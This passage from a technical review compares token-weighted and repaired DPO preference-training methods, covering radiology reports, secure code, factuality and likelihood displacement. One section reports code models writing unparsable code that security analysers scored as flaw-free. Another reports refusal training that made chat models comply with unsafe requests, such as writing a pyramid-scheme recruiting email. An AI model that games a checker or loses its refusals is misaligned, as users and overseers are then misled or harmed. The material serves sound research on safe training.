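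Ignoring the shared lines made almost no difference. The models with $\gamma=1$ and $\gamma=0$ have overlapping confidence intervals on both the number of comparisons and clinical accuracy, as expected from the cancellation argument for pairs of this kind. The results for $\gamma=0.5$ don't fit that argument, or any simple account in which reducing the weight on shared lines steadily helps. That model made the fewest comparisons and the most clinical errors. The experts found a major error in 28 of its 33 reports, against 21 for the original model. Banerjee and colleagues call the loss of accuracy slight. Thirty-three studies are too few to settle its size, but RadGraph-F1 also fell, and the drop was significant when they scored against the unedited reports. On RadCliQ, the metric they trust most to reflect radiologists' opinion, this model was about level with the original. They selected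 the best saved version of each model separately, so part of the difference could come from how long each had trained rather than from $\gamma$.

The experiment also tested whether DPO was necessary. Ordinary fine-tuning on the edited reports gave the best clinical accuracy but hardly reduced the number of comparisons. The researchers conclude that better data alone can't remove them, but their own counts weaken this conclusion. GPT-4 removed only about 60% of the comparisons, leaving 23,169 lines that contained one, or 1.17 per report. The fine-tuned model wrote 1.28 such lines per report, close to the rate in its training data. A fair test would need edited reports with no comparisons.

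DPO was less affected by the same errors. Of the remaining references, 10,583 were in lines that GPT-4 had wrongly judged clean. Those lines appear in both reports of a pair, so they barely affected the gap. The other 12,586 were in rewritten lines, where training raised their probability, but comparisons still became rarer.

### Computer code, where masking alone did damage

Experience with computer code suggests that giving correct text a weight of 0 is less safe than it looks. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) used pairs of nearly identical programs, one with a security flaw and one without. Its method, Localized Preference Optimization, finds the tokens that differ and applies the preference loss only to them. Models trained with that loss alone began to write code that was incoherent or could not be parsed. The security analysers found no flaws in such code, so the models appeared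 to have improved.

The remedy was to add an ordinary likelihood term on all the other tokens of the secure program. With that term and a new training set, security problems fell by 19–40% on four benchmarks, while scores on two coding benchmarks rose by 3–10%. Masking may have done more damage here than in the radiology experiment because this method's loss, unlike the radiology one, has no reference model, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure. A developer who uses a mask to penalise specific tokens may still need a separate term to protect the rest.

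### Mask-DPO and false sentences

The case for weights is stronger when the two responses are independent answers to a question. In *Mask-DPO*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 answers to each training question from Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. A second model, ANAH-v2, marked each sentence as true or false, and the answers with the highest and lowest shares of true sentences became the preferred and dispreferred responses. The loss counts only the true sentences of the preferred answer and the false sentences of the dispreferred one, and gives all others a weight of 0.

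The training set had 8,046 questions on 2,682 topics. None of the 177 test questions or their topics appeared in it. To test transfer to a task absent from training, the researchers also asked for 183 biographies. They scored the answers with ANAH-v2 and FactScore, which breaks an answer into separate claims and reports the percentage that are correct.

| Model | New topics, ANAH-v2 | New topics, FactScore | Biographies, FactScore |
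|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.2 | 19.4 | 30.3 |
| with ordinary DPO on the same pairs | 68.4 | 23.4 | not reported |
| with Mask-DPO | 77.5 | 25.6 | 39.4 |
| with FactTune, an earlier DPO method | 56.8 | 22.7 | 38.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, untrained | 53.4 | 21.9 | 40.5 |

On new topics, masking improved on ordinary DPO by 9 points when ANAH-v2 scored the answers, but by only 2 points on FactScore. The FactScore result is safer to rely on, because ANAH-v2 also chose the training sentences. ANAH-v2 also counts sentences with no factual content as correct, which rewards a model for filling its answers with them.

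The biographies improved by 9 points, largely because the model made fewer claims. False claims per biography fell from 31.6 to 15.2, but correct ones also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2, a loss of more than a quarter. Gu and colleagues didn't report ordinary DPO on this task, so we can't tell from their results whether masking helped or hindered the transfer to biographies. FactTune, which uses ordinary DPO on differently labelled pairs, came within 1.4 points of their result.

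### More topics or more questions

A developer with a limited budget for labelled pairs can spread them across many subjects or cover fewer subjects in depth. Gu and colleagues trained models both ways and used ANAH-v2 to score them on new topics.

| Training questions | Fewer topics, three questions each | All 2,682 topics, fewer questions each |
|---|---|---|
| 2,682 | 65.0 (894 topics) | 69.0 (one question) |
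| 5,364 | 71.6 (1,788 topics) | 73.0 (two questions) |
| 8,046 | 77.5 | 77.5 |

For the same amount of data, covering more topics was better than adding questions per topic, by 4 points at the smallest size and 1.5 at the middle one. The paper emphasises that each added third of the topics brought a larger gain than each added question per topic. That comparison is less informative, because both series end at the same model, so the one that starts lower must gain more.

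The gain also depended on how close the training topics were to the test topics. The researchers measured this distance using the model's own internal representation and split the training set into a near half and a far half. Training on the near half gave a score of 73.4, against 68.9 for the far half, a gap of 4.5 points. The gap shrank to less than 1 point when they measured distance with another model's representation, and it was about as small with a random split. The pattern repeated when they trained InternLM2-7B, with a gap of 2.4 points.

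Gu and colleagues explain this with a graph of topics inside each model. Topics that the model represents similarly are easily confused, and correcting one also corrects its neighbours. The near and far results support a limited role for distance. Training on the far half alone raised the score by about 20 points from 49.2, and training on the near half instead added another 4.5. Most of the improvement reached distant topics too, so a general change in how readily the model makes doubtful claims fits the results at least as well as corrections spreading between neighbours.

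They also argue that training changed what the model knows, not only which answer it prefers. To test this, they sampled up to 256 answers per question and kept the one with the best ANAH-v2 score. The trained model stayed ahead at every sample size, but its lead shrank from 23 points with one answer to 13 with 256. The original model's best of 16 answers also scored higher than a single answer from the trained model (73.4 against 70.7). Much of the benefit therefore came from shifting probability towards good answers that the original model could already give.

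Results outside factual questions were mixed. The score on MATH (competition problems) dropped from 52.7 to 47.7, and two coding scores fell by 1 to 2 points, but scores rose on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). The paper calls the effects marginal, though 5 points on MATH is a noticeable loss. It gives no such scores for ordinary DPO, so it is unclear whether masking reduced these losses.

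### GAW-PO and tokens that resemble good behaviour

Sentence labels require a reliable annotator, and in mathematics or code even a good one may struggle to find the token where an answer went wrong. In *GAW-PO*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) compute the weights from gradients instead of sentence labels. For each token in the rejected response, they test whether making it less likely would also make the preferred response less likely. As with transfer in general, this happens when the two gradients have a positive inner product.

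The calculation takes place once, before training:

1. A small adapter attached to the frozen starting model supplies the parameters for the gradients, because comparing gradients over all 7 billion parameters would cost too much.
2. For each preferred response, the method adds up the token gradients, dividing each by $2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability. Without this division, the few tokens that surprise the model would dominate the sum. The result is the direction $g^+_{\text{pair}}$, and its average over the whole dataset is $g^+_{\text{global}}$.
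3. Each rejected token, with gradient $g_t^-$, receives the larger of its two inner products as a score: $s_t=\max\big(\langle g_t^-,g^+_{\text{pair}}\rangle,\langle g_t^-,g^+_{\text{global}}\rangle\big)$.
4. Dividing by the largest absolute score in the same response and applying a sigmoid turns the score into a weight:

$$w_t=\sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'}|s_{t'}|}\right)$$

Tokens in the preferred response keep a weight of 1. The fraction in the formula always lies between −1 and 1, so every rejected token has a weight between 0.27 and 0.73. The method therefore weakens the penalty on all rejected tokens, including the faulty ones, and the strongest penalty in a response is at most 2.7 times the weakest. In one rejected answer, which misclassified chemical oxides, the word "acid" had a low weight where it was correct and a high weight where it was wrong, a distinction that a list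 of bad words could not make.

Dutulescu and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B, a fully open model, on about 209,000 preference pairs and tested it on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering. GAW-PO averaged 41.99, against 41.02 for DPO and 39.86 for the starting model. It scored highest of all the methods on eight benchmarks, but on GPQA it scored 29.8, below the starting model's 31.5. The gain over DPO is hard to attribute to the weighting, because GAW-PO trained with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and the DPO baseline used a rate one-fifth as large. In a separate series of runs at the higher rate, the two methods performed similarly at the larger values of $\beta$, including the usual 0.1.

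The clearer result comes from small $\beta$, which lets the model move further from the reference. DPO did best at about 0.02 and lost almost all its performance at 0.002, where GAW-PO reached its highest average, 47.82, after improving steadily as $\beta$ fell. Two control experiments at 0.002 separate the effect of choosing tokens from that of weakening the penalty. Giving every rejected token the same weight of 0.489, the average of GAW-PO's weights, scored 45.73, and random weights scored 44.46. Most of the protection from collapse thus came from a weaker penalty, and choosing the tokens added about 2 points. The choice mattered far more for coding. On HumanEval+, GAW-PO's weights scored 75.4, the uniform ones 62.4 and the random ones 53.9.

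The form of the loss may explain why even a uniform weight helps. At $\beta=0.002$, a gap of 500 log units moves the input of the sigmoid by only 1, so DPO keeps widening the gap long after the model has learned the preference. The ordinary DPO loss does not change if the log-likelihoods of both responses fall by the same amount. With a weight of 0.489 on the rejected side, a fall of 20 log units in each narrows the weighted gap by about 10 units and the loss rises. The lower weight therefore discourages likelihood displacement, whichever tokens cause it. However, as Dutulescu and colleagues acknowledge, the weighted loss no longer follows from the reward objective behind DPO. Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar (2025), in *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One*, recover some related losses by replacing the fixed reference with a distribution that depends on the model being trained.

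All 11 benchmarks measure capability, and none measures how often the model produces undesired text. GAW-PO might suppress such text less well than DPO, since its penalties are weaker at the same $\beta$. It could also lower the penalty on a stock phrase that the developer wants to remove, if the phrase appears in many preferred responses and so aligns with the average preferred direction.

### Labels, and tests of narrower targeting

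Other researchers have looked for easier ways to obtain token weights. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prompt the model to judge which of two responses is better, then weight each token by the attention it receives during that judgement. Their method beat DPO on general tests of answer quality, but in one of their models the most heavily weighted tokens were mostly verdicts such as "True", "Neutral" and "No". Such weights would probably miss a false detail in the middle of a paragraph. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) takes its weights from a reward model, and gave "water" a high weight in one answer that listed tap water as a form of rainforest precipitation. Poor weights can also make results worse than training without weights. When Gu and colleagues tried SePO, which estimates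 token importance with a separately trained model, it scored 58.5 on their new topics, 10 points below ordinary DPO, perhaps because the separate model had never seen their task.

The three main experiments ask for very different amounts of labelling, and each tested only part of what narrower targeting might change.

| Method | Labels beyond the preference pair | Effect of narrower weights on transfer | Effect of narrower weights on cost |
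|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology DPO | A label for every line, and rewrites | No clear change at $\gamma=0$; fewer invented comparisons at $\gamma=0.5$ | No clear change at $\gamma=0$; more clinical errors at $\gamma=0.5$ |
| Mask-DPO | True or false for every sentence | Better on new topics; not tested on biographies | Not tested |
| GAW-PO | None, but 63 GPU-hours of computation | Not tested | Much lower at small $\beta$, mostly from weaker penalties |

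GAW-PO takes about one and a half times the GPU time of a training run, though the result of one calculation can be reused in every later run on the same data. Line and sentence labels take less computation if a suitable annotator exists, but the annotator's mistakes affect the loss. If the annotator marks a false sentence as correct, Mask-DPO raises the sentence's probability when it is in the preferred answer and fails to penalise it when it is in the dispreferred one.

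A developer can also change how the preference pairs are built instead of weighting the offending lines. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation*, object that most DPO training on radiology reports compares the model's report with the radiologist's, so the model learns the radiologist's phrasing along with the findings. They match the medical findings in the two reports to identify which are invented, missing or wrongly asserted. GPT-4o then rewrites the model's report with the correct findings, keeping as much of the original wording as possible. Ordinary DPO on such pairs concentrates on the findings, because the shared wording largely cancels. Training on these pairs, together with others that vary the image and target uncertain findings, improved clinical accuracy over earlier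 DPO methods on two chest X-ray collections and one of endoscopy images. The method requires a correct report for every training image, and a developer trying to suppress a bad habit in open-ended conversation usually won't have an equivalent reference answer.

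## Refusal training that reduced refusals, and the repairs proposed

In the radiology experiments, pairs of nearly identical reports worked well because their shared lines cancelled, but pairs of answers with similar meanings can do serious harm. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, and afterwards both refused far fewer. They trace this to likelihood displacement. The preferred refusals lost probability along with the dispreferred ones, and answers that complied with the request gained it.

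Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the probability goes to responses about as good as the preferred one, such as the same refusal in other words. They call it catastrophic when the probability goes to something much worse, though the preference loss is the same in both cases.

### Training on a single word

Other researchers had blamed displacement on limited model capacity, the number of training examples, response length or the fine-tuning that usually comes before DPO. Razin and colleagues tested whether it would still occur with one prompt and one-word answers. Each prompt asked whether the model would make a particular statement, taken from a set about whether the ends justify the means.

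The researchers used three open models from 2024, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They first gave each model one round of ordinary fine-tuning on 1,000 of these prompts, with answers such as "Yes", "Sure", "No" and "Never". They then ran 100 steps of DPO on a single random prompt, training the model to prefer one word to another. They repeated this for ten prompts and discarded any run in which the loss ever rose. In the table, "No" and " No" (with a leading space) are separate tokens with separate probabilities.

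| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Largest fall in the preferred word | Contrary words that gained | Largest gains after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | none | " Yes" +0.60 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes", " Yes", " yes" | " No" +0.44, " no" +0.40 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | none | "Yes" +0.71 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" | "No" +0.84 |
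| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | none | " yes" +0.69 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" | "Sure" +0.86 |

The preferred word's probability fell a lot in every row of the table, so displacement can occur with short answers and few examples. Words with the opposite meaning became more likely only when the preferred and dispreferred words were similar in meaning. For example, training OLMo-1B to say "No" rather than "Never" made it more likely to say "Yes".

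The last column shows that the result is less alarming than the paper's summary suggests. The table gives the largest fall between any two steps of a run, and some of these falls were temporary. In OLMo-1B, "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average by step 5, but by step 25 " no" had gained 0.90 and the model was giving the intended answer again. In Gemma-2B, "yes" or "Yeah" was among the top three gains in at most three of the ten runs, and "No" finished well above where it started. The early steps still matter, because ordinary preference training goes through its data only once or a few times and could stop before the model recovers.

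Gemma-2B still shifted from "No" towards "Yes" without the preliminary fine-tuning, though the other two models showed no contrary words. With IPO, a method related to DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two responses, OLMo-1B's probability of "No" fell from 0.88 to 0.01, while "Yes" and "Sure" became more likely.

### Why "Yes" gains when "Never" loses

The explanation lies in how a network scores tokens. After reading the prompt, the network represents the text so far as a list of numbers, the hidden vector $h$. Each token $z$ has its own vector $W_z$, called its unembedding, and its score in the softmax is the inner product $\langle W_z,h\rangle$.

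DPO widens the gap between $\log\pi(y_w)$ and $\log\pi(y_l)$. For one-token answers the softmax denominator cancels, so the gap is $\langle W_{y_w}-W_{y_l},\,h\rangle$ and the quickest way to widen it is to move $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}$. A step of size $\eta$ in that direction changes the score of every token $z$ by

$$\eta\,\langle W_z,\;W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}\rangle$$

The tokens that gain most are therefore those whose vectors align with the difference between the two words' vectors, and they need not resemble the preferred word.

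A model with four words and two-dimensional vectors is enough to show the effect. Let "No" be (−1.0, 0.2) and "Never" be (−1.5, 0.1), so "No" minus "Never" is (0.5, 0.1). Suppose $h$ starts at (−1, 0) and training adds this difference to it three times.

| Word | Vector | Inner product with (0.5, 0.1) | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (−1.0, 0.2) | −0.48 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
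| Never (dispreferred) | (−1.5, 0.1) | −0.74 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| Nope | (−1.0, 0.3) | −0.47 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Yes | (1.0, 0.2) | +0.52 | 0.04 | 0.49 |

The training succeeded in making "No" more likely than "Never", when it had been less likely before. But the probability of "Yes" also rose from 4% to 49%. The first coordinate roughly measures how affirmative a word is, and "Never" is further in the negative direction than "No", so moving from "Never" towards "No" also means moving towards "Yes". "Nope", which would have been a good answer, becomes less likely because it is on the negative side, like both words in the pair.

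Real vectors have thousands of dimensions, but the measurements fit this account. In all six cases in the first table, the difference between the two words' vectors pointed mostly at right angles to the preferred word. For "No" and "Never" in Gemma-2B, the component at right angles to "No" had a length of 3.14, and the component along it had a length of 0.16. Similarity to "No" therefore had little effect on which words gained.

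The calculation treats $h$ as freely adjustable, but in a real network $h$ depends on weights that all prompts share. Training also changes the unembeddings, and that change favours the preferred word. Razin and colleagues prove that if $h$ stays fixed and only the unembeddings change, the preferred word cannot lose probability in this one-prompt setting, so the squeezing effect alone doesn't explain displacement.

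### A similarity score for longer answers

A longer answer has a hidden vector at every position, and displacement also depends on how these vectors line up between the two answers. Razin and colleagues derive an exact expression for one pair, which weights every product of hidden vectors by a coefficient between −2 and 2. They found that on average more than 69% of the coefficients were positive, and replaced them all with 1. The result is the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

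$$\text{CHES}=\Big\langle\sum_{k}h^{w}_{k},\;\sum_{k'}h^{l}_{k'}\Big\rangle-\Big\|\sum_{k}h^{w}_{k}\Big\|^2$$

where $h^w_k$ is the hidden vector just before token $k$ of the preferred answer and $h^l_{k'}$ is its counterpart in the dispreferred one. A higher score predicts more displacement. If the preferred answer's vectors sum to (2, 1), a dispreferred answer with the sum (3, 1) gives 7 − 5 = 2, and one with the sum (−1, 3) gives 1 − 5 = −4. The score depends on the model as well as on the text, and computing it takes one pass over the data without any training.

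CHES replaces the coefficients with 1, which is crude, so the researchers tested it. They ranked pairs from UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, two public preference datasets, by CHES, then trained models separately on sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The higher a set ranked on UltraFeedback, the more the preferred answers' log-probability fell, and in the lowest sets it rose. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement, although earlier work had suggested it would. So the edited radiology reports aren't necessarily risky pairs just because they share most of their wording.

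Longer dispreferred answers raise the score because they contribute more hidden vectors, and hidden vectors from different answers nearly always have a positive inner product. For the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues therefore divided the score's first term by the product of the two answers' lengths and its second term by the square of the preferred answer's length.

### Two refusals in the same pair

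Razin and colleagues used 435 of the 450 unsafe requests in the SORRY-Bench test set, 85% for training and the rest for testing. The models were Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose developers had already trained them to refuse many such requests. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, the researchers marked it as preferred. Otherwise, a reward model chose between the two.

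Because the models already refused most of the time, both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the requests. For those requests, DPO trained the model to prefer one refusal to another. After one pass through the data, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. Refusal rates on the test requests fell by similar amounts. In one example, Llama refused in both of its original answers to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but wrote the email after training.

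No part of the training rewarded helpfulness, so the fall in refusals was not the loss of safety that developers often accept in exchange for helpfulness. The learning rate may partly explain the size of the fall. The researchers chose the highest rate that still reduced the training loss, and a lower one might have preserved more refusals.

Training only on pairs with two refusals reduced refusals about as much as training on the full data, and so did training only on pairs with two non-refusals. Both kinds of pair tended to have higher CHES scores than pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal.

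### Better pairs or a supervised term

Razin and colleagues compared three remedies. The first added a supervised term to the loss, $-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$, to raise the probability of the preferred answer. The second kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. The third replaced the models' own answers with human-labelled ones, pairing a refusal with a non-refusal for every request.

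| Training | Change in preferred log-probability, Gemma | The same, Llama | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the original pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| with a supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 | No fall |
| on the 5% with lowest CHES | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the supervised term |
| on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | No fall |

All three repairs prevented the fall in refusals. Filtering increased refusals more than the supervised term did, even though the researchers had chosen that term's weight to maximise the refusal rate on the training requests.

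The two remedies rank in the opposite order when judged by the log-probability of the preferred refusals. With filtering, the model refused more often, even though the preferred refusals were still much less likely than before, by a factor of about $e^{46}$ for Gemma. Probability must have moved from those particular refusals to other refusals. A developer who tracked only the preferred answer's log-probability would have judged the better remedy a failure.

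Filtering may also have helped by reducing the amount of training, since keeping 5% of about 370 pairs left only 18. The comparison includes no run on 18 random pairs, which would show how much of the benefit came from selecting the right pairs and how much from stopping early. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but beyond that refusals fell again. The run on human-labelled pairs is stronger evidence for separation because it used the full set of requests, though at one-fifth of the learning rate. None of these figures measures whether the models also began to refuse harmless requests.

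### Holding up the preferred response

Other researchers have tried to prevent displacement by changing the loss, which would spare developers from discarding data. Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive in 2024. With $\hat r_\theta(y)$ again standing for $\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(y_w)-\hat r_\theta(y_l)-\lambda\max(0,\,-\hat r_\theta(y_w))\big)\Big]$$

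The last term is zero when the preferred response is at least as likely as under the reference model. Below that level, the term cancels some or all of the gain from suppressing the dispreferred response.

Cho and colleagues object that DPO-Positive leaves the main imbalance in place, because driving the dispreferred response to zero still brings the loss to its minimum, as long as the preferred response keeps some probability. Their own repair, Bounded DPO (June 2025), replaces the dispreferred response's probability with a mixture:

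$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BDPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\kappa\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)+(1-\kappa)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

where $\kappa$ lies between 0 and 1. Even if the model never produces the dispreferred response, the denominator stays at $(1-\kappa)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$. Suppression can therefore earn only a limited amount, and after that the loss can improve only if the preferred response rises.

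The difference shows up in the case Cho and colleagues plot, where the reference probabilities are 0.4 for the preferred response, 0.1 for the dispreferred one and 0.5 for all others together. The next table gives each loss for three possible results of training, with $\beta=0.1$. Values can be compared only within a row, where training favours the lowest.

| Loss | Both fall: 0.20, 0.001, others 0.799 | Preferred stays level: 0.40, 0.001, others 0.599 | Preferred rises: 0.60, 0.05, others 0.35 |
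|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.517 | 0.489 | 0.640 |
| DPO with supervised term, $\alpha=0.1$ | 0.677 | 0.581 | 0.691 |
| DPO with supervised term, $\alpha=1$ | 2.126 | 1.405 | 1.151 |
| DPO-Positive, $\lambda=5$ | 0.671 | 0.489 | 0.640 |
| Bounded DPO, $\kappa=0.5$ | 0.694 | 0.660 | 0.659 |

DPO's loss is lower for the result in which both responses become less likely than for the one in which the preferred response becomes more likely. DPO-Positive reverses that order, but its loss is lowest when the preferred response's probability stays level and all the probability taken from the dispreferred one goes to other responses. If those include compliance with an unsafe request, nothing in the loss discourages it. The supervised term leads to the intended result only when its weight is large. Cho and colleagues found the same pattern in their plots, where weights of 0.01 and 0.1 behaved like plain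 DPO, a weight of 1 worked well, and a weight of 10 pulled the model far from the reference.

Bounded DPO ranks the results in the intended order, though by a tiny margin here. Cho and colleagues prove two properties for a dataset with a single pair. At the minimum of the loss, the preferred response has probability 1 and the dispreferred one has probability 0. If the loss never rises during training, the preferred response's probability never falls below $(1-\kappa)$ times its reference value, so it can at most halve when $\kappa=0.5$. With thousands of pairs, the average loss can fall while the loss on one pair rises, so the bound doesn't carry over directly.

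They compared the losses on real language models and on an artificial task with four prompts and four responses to each. On the artificial task, the dispreferred responses still dominated training under DPO-Positive, which can raise the probability of responses absent from the data. They report that Bounded DPO balanced the preferred and dispreferred responses better than existing methods and also outperformed them on real models.

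### A penalty that rewards lower probability

DPO is derived from an objective that penalises the model for moving away from the reference, yet the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected response can fall far. *C2-DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) finds a reason in the derivation. The original penalty covers all possible responses, but the paper shows that the same DPO loss follows from a penalty that covers only the responses in the dataset, and this narrower penalty behaves differently.

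Let $t=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the ratio of a response's current probability to its original one. The response contributes $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,t\log t$ to the KL divergence. This term is zero at $t=1$, negative between 0 and 1, and lowest at $t=1/e$, or about 0.37. The full penalty covers every response, so it includes those that gain the probability others lose, and the total is never negative. The partial penalty covers only the two responses in the pair, so training can reduce it by making both less likely.

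Asadi and colleagues prove that any optimum of the partial problem gives a response in the dataset at most 37% of its original probability if some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward. This condition is usually easy to meet because the dataset may contain only two of the many possible answers to a prompt. The proof covers only the optimum of this problem, which leads to the DPO loss, and not the path that training takes. In their experiments, a larger $\beta$ still kept DPO's outputs closer to the reference model, even though the loss doesn't explicitly penalise changes outside the dataset.

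One proposed repair, Constrained Controlled DPO (February 2025), keeps the DPO objective but limits how much the combined probability of the preferred and rejected responses can change between the reference model and the trained one. If that combined probability stays the same, none of it can shift to other responses. The constraints need no extra computation. In tests on two datasets and three models of up to 13 billion parameters, the method scored higher than DPO and several alternatives on MT-Bench, in which a stronger model grades answers to 80 multi-turn questions.

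Some of the same researchers later changed the charge itself, in a paper for the ICLR 2026 conference, *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*. KL divergence is one of a family of measures in which a function $f(t)$ replaces $t\log t$. They prove that the lowest point of $f$ must be at $t=1$ or above if the loss is to avoid the built-in reward for displacement. Their choice is $f(t)=\tfrac12(\log t)^2$, which is lowest at exactly 1. It leads to a loss called SquaredPO:

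$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SquaredPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\,\frac{\log t_w}{t_w}-\beta\,\frac{\log t_l}{t_l}\right)\right]$$

where $t_w$ and $t_l$ are the ratios for the preferred and dispreferred responses. Compared with DPO, each logarithm is divided by its ratio. A preferred response at half its original probability counts twice as heavily as it would in DPO, which creates pressure to bring it back.

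The formula also makes the loss easy to minimise, which may matter more. With $\beta=0.01$, as in the paper's experiments, and the preferred response's probability unchanged, the loss almost vanishes once the dispreferred response falls to about 1% of its original probability, a drop of 4.7 log units. The input to the sigmoid is then 5, which DPO would reach only with a gap of 500 log units. SquaredPO also stops rewarding increases in the preferred response's probability early, because $\log t/t$ peaks at $t=e$. A 100-token answer reaches that point when the probability of each token has risen by just 1%.

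To test it, the researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, with four passes through the data. GPT-4 compared the trained model's summaries with the original model's, and the table gives the percentage of comparisons the trained model won.

| Passes through the data | SquaredPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8 | 51.8 |
| 2 | 50.6 | 45.0 |
| 4 | 51.0 | 34.7 |

Longer training with DPO made the summaries much worse, while longer training with SquaredPO did not. But SquaredPO never won more than 51% of the comparisons, so it avoided the damage without improving the model's summarising much. After one pass, the two methods scored almost the same on two general benchmarks. SquaredPO scored 7.924 on MT-Bench and 29.2% on AlpacaEval 2 after correction for length, and DPO scored 7.925 and 29.6%. The researchers used standard DPO settings without tuning them for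 SquaredPO, which may have hurt its results.

Preferred responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO, and the most extreme falls disappeared. Of the preferred responses that fell during the first pass, 4.21% kept falling in each of the next three, compared with nearly all under DPO. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* acknowledges that its condition on $f$ is necessary but may not be sufficient. In the earlier example, with $\beta=0.1$, SquaredPO's loss is practically zero whether the preferred response falls to 0.20 or stays at 0.40, so the loss doesn't rule out displacement. It does remove the reason to keep lowering the dispreferred response's probability once that response has become rare.

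### Counting every other response as one

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, tried to constrain the total probability of responses outside the labelled pair. They show that DPO's loss, if averaged over all possible responses, would split into two parts. One part raises or lowers each response's probability according to how often people prefer it. The other keeps the model near the reference model and doesn't depend on preferences. In practice, DPO estimates both parts from labelled pairs alone, so the second no longer determines the absolute probabilities.

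Since the second part needs no labels, it can cover unlabelled responses too. There are far too many to list, so Guo and colleagues treat them all as a single "hyper response" $H$. Its probability is 1 minus the probabilities of the labelled responses, which DPO computes anyway. For one pair, their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRO}}=-\frac{\beta}{8}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}+\frac{\rho}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{a,b}\Big[D\big(\hat r_\theta(a)-\hat r_\theta(b)\big)\Big]$$

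where $a$ and $b$ are drawn from the set $\{y_w,y_l,H\}$ and $\rho$ sets the strength of the second part. The function $D(z)=-\tfrac12\log\big(4\,\sigma(z)\,\sigma(-z)\big)$ is zero at $z=0$ and grows in both directions, so it charges for any difference in how far two of the three have moved from the reference.

If $\rho$ is large enough, the loss has an optimum at which the probability of $H$ is a fixed multiple $C$ of its probability under the reference model. The preferred response ends above $C$ times its original probability and the dispreferred one below. In the earlier example, the starting probabilities were 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. With $\beta=1$, $\rho=2$ and the three drawn equally often, the optimum is about 0.64 for the preferred response, 0.03 for the dispreferred one and 0.33 for everything else. Compliance with an unsafe request could then have a probability of at most 0.33, whereas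 DPO sets no such limit.

Guo and colleagues tested the method on paired comparisons, good-or-bad labels and numerical scores. They report that it matched or beat DPO and methods designed for each type of label. With good-or-bad labels, it performed about as well when bad examples outnumbered good ones 100 to 1 as when there were equal numbers of each, which would suit a developer whose data are mostly flagged text.

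### What the guarantees cover in a full-length answer

The repairs differ in what they guarantee about responses outside the pair. The supervised term and DPO-Positive only support the preferred response. SquaredPO weakens the pressure to displace that response but doesn't guarantee where the probability goes. Constrained Controlled DPO limits how much probability can leave the pair. Bounded DPO moves the probability to the preferred response, but only at the minimum of its loss and for a single pair. At its optimum, Guo and colleagues' loss fixes the total probability of all unlabelled responses, but not how that total is divided among them.

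These guarantees are weaker for full-length answers than the four-word example suggests. Any one 100-token refusal starts with almost no probability, so the unlabelled answers hold nearly all of it before training and normally still do afterwards. Fixing their total therefore constrains almost nothing, because probability could still move from other refusals to compliance within that total. $C$ is close to 1 in this situation, and Guo and colleagues' guarantee then ensures only that the stored refusal ends more likely than it began. Limiting how much probability leaves the pair is equally weak, since the pair had almost none to lose.

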